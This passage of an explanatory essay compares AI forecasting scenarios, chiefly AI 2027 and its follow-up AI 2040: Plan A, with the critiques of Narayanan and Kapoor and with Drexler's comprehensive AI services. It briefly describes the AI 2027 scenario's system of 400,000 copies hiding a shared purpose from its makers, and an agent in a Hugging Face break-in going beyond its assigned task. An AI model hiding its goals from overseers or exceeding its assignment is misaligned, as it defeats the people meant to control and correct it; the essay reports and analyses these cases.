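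Lifland replied that vague forecasts are safer but less useful. The team tried to make the main features, such as the overall speed and the misalignment, as likely as possible, then added details they knew were improbable. He also pointed out that a cautious writer can make a story too ordinary. If an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52 percent.

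This is a good defence as long as readers know which parts are the main features. A better argument for detail is that it exposed weaknesses. The team tried to write a happy ending that would still work if aligning the machines took longer than a few months. They could not find believable government decisions that allowed enough time, and so discovered how much their optimism depended on international politics. Critics were also able to find the faults in the timelines model, and the 10 percent figure, because the team had published its assumptions and not just a general statement that AI progress will accelerate.

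*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* explicitly assumes no wars, pandemics or serious supply problems, and no slowdown chosen by governments or companies. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 were short, but they already break the last assumption, so the forecast doesn't cover this case.

Detail would be less of a drawback in a set of contrasting stories, since a planner could look for measures that help in most of them. CFG, a European think tank, distinguishes such sets, including Shell's energy scenarios, from the single AI storyline Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In that story, Kokotajlo correctly predicted restrictions on chip exports and models that reason step by step. *AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors offered prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones they received.

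Their next scenario was *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in this scenario the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. The 11 percent calculation weakens a proposal less than a prediction, because people can choose to make many of a proposal's details true. Lifland said that writing a scenario forces the team to work out every rule such an agreement would need.

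### Whether superintelligence is worth planning for

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to planning around superintelligence at all. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines can far surpass people, and think safety depends more on how much power people give the machines. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and dangerous uses need careful testing.

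Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparing for the wrong future does harm. If governments restrict advanced AI to a few trusted companies because they fear superintelligence, and AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the restrictions will have needlessly concentrated power and weakened competition. They prefer resilience, through measures such as better cyberdefences that help whichever forecast is right.

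This is sound advice for a government that cannot tell which forecast to believe. But the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen inside one company, which does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads suggests that AI can spread quickly inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research need not change the outside world equally fast. Their argument is therefore more useful for deciding what society should prepare for than what a laboratory should test before its model helps design the next one.

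In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI could have superintelligent abilities but expects them to come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might propose designs for a chip, another look for faults in them, and a third test the best ones, while people choose what to build. Some services would develop new services, so AI research can speed itself up without any single machine that rewrites itself or has plans for the world.

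Drexler's services could pass every milestone in the table. If together they did AI research far better than the best people, they would meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superintelligent AI researcher, which specifies performance but not mechanism or goal. In *AI 2027*, the system at that milestone is a collective of 400,000 copies with a shared purpose that it hides from its makers. Drexler's services have no such purpose, and the main dangers come from what people ask them to do and how they interact with each other.

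Companies in 2026 have built something between the two. They give separate tasks to copies of one general model, as Drexler would, but the copies are agents that make and carry out plans. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a narrow assignment does not by itself stop an agent from going beyond it. Drexler could reply that this is a reason to build fewer agents. A laboratory that specifies only the performance it wants has not yet decided whether to do that.
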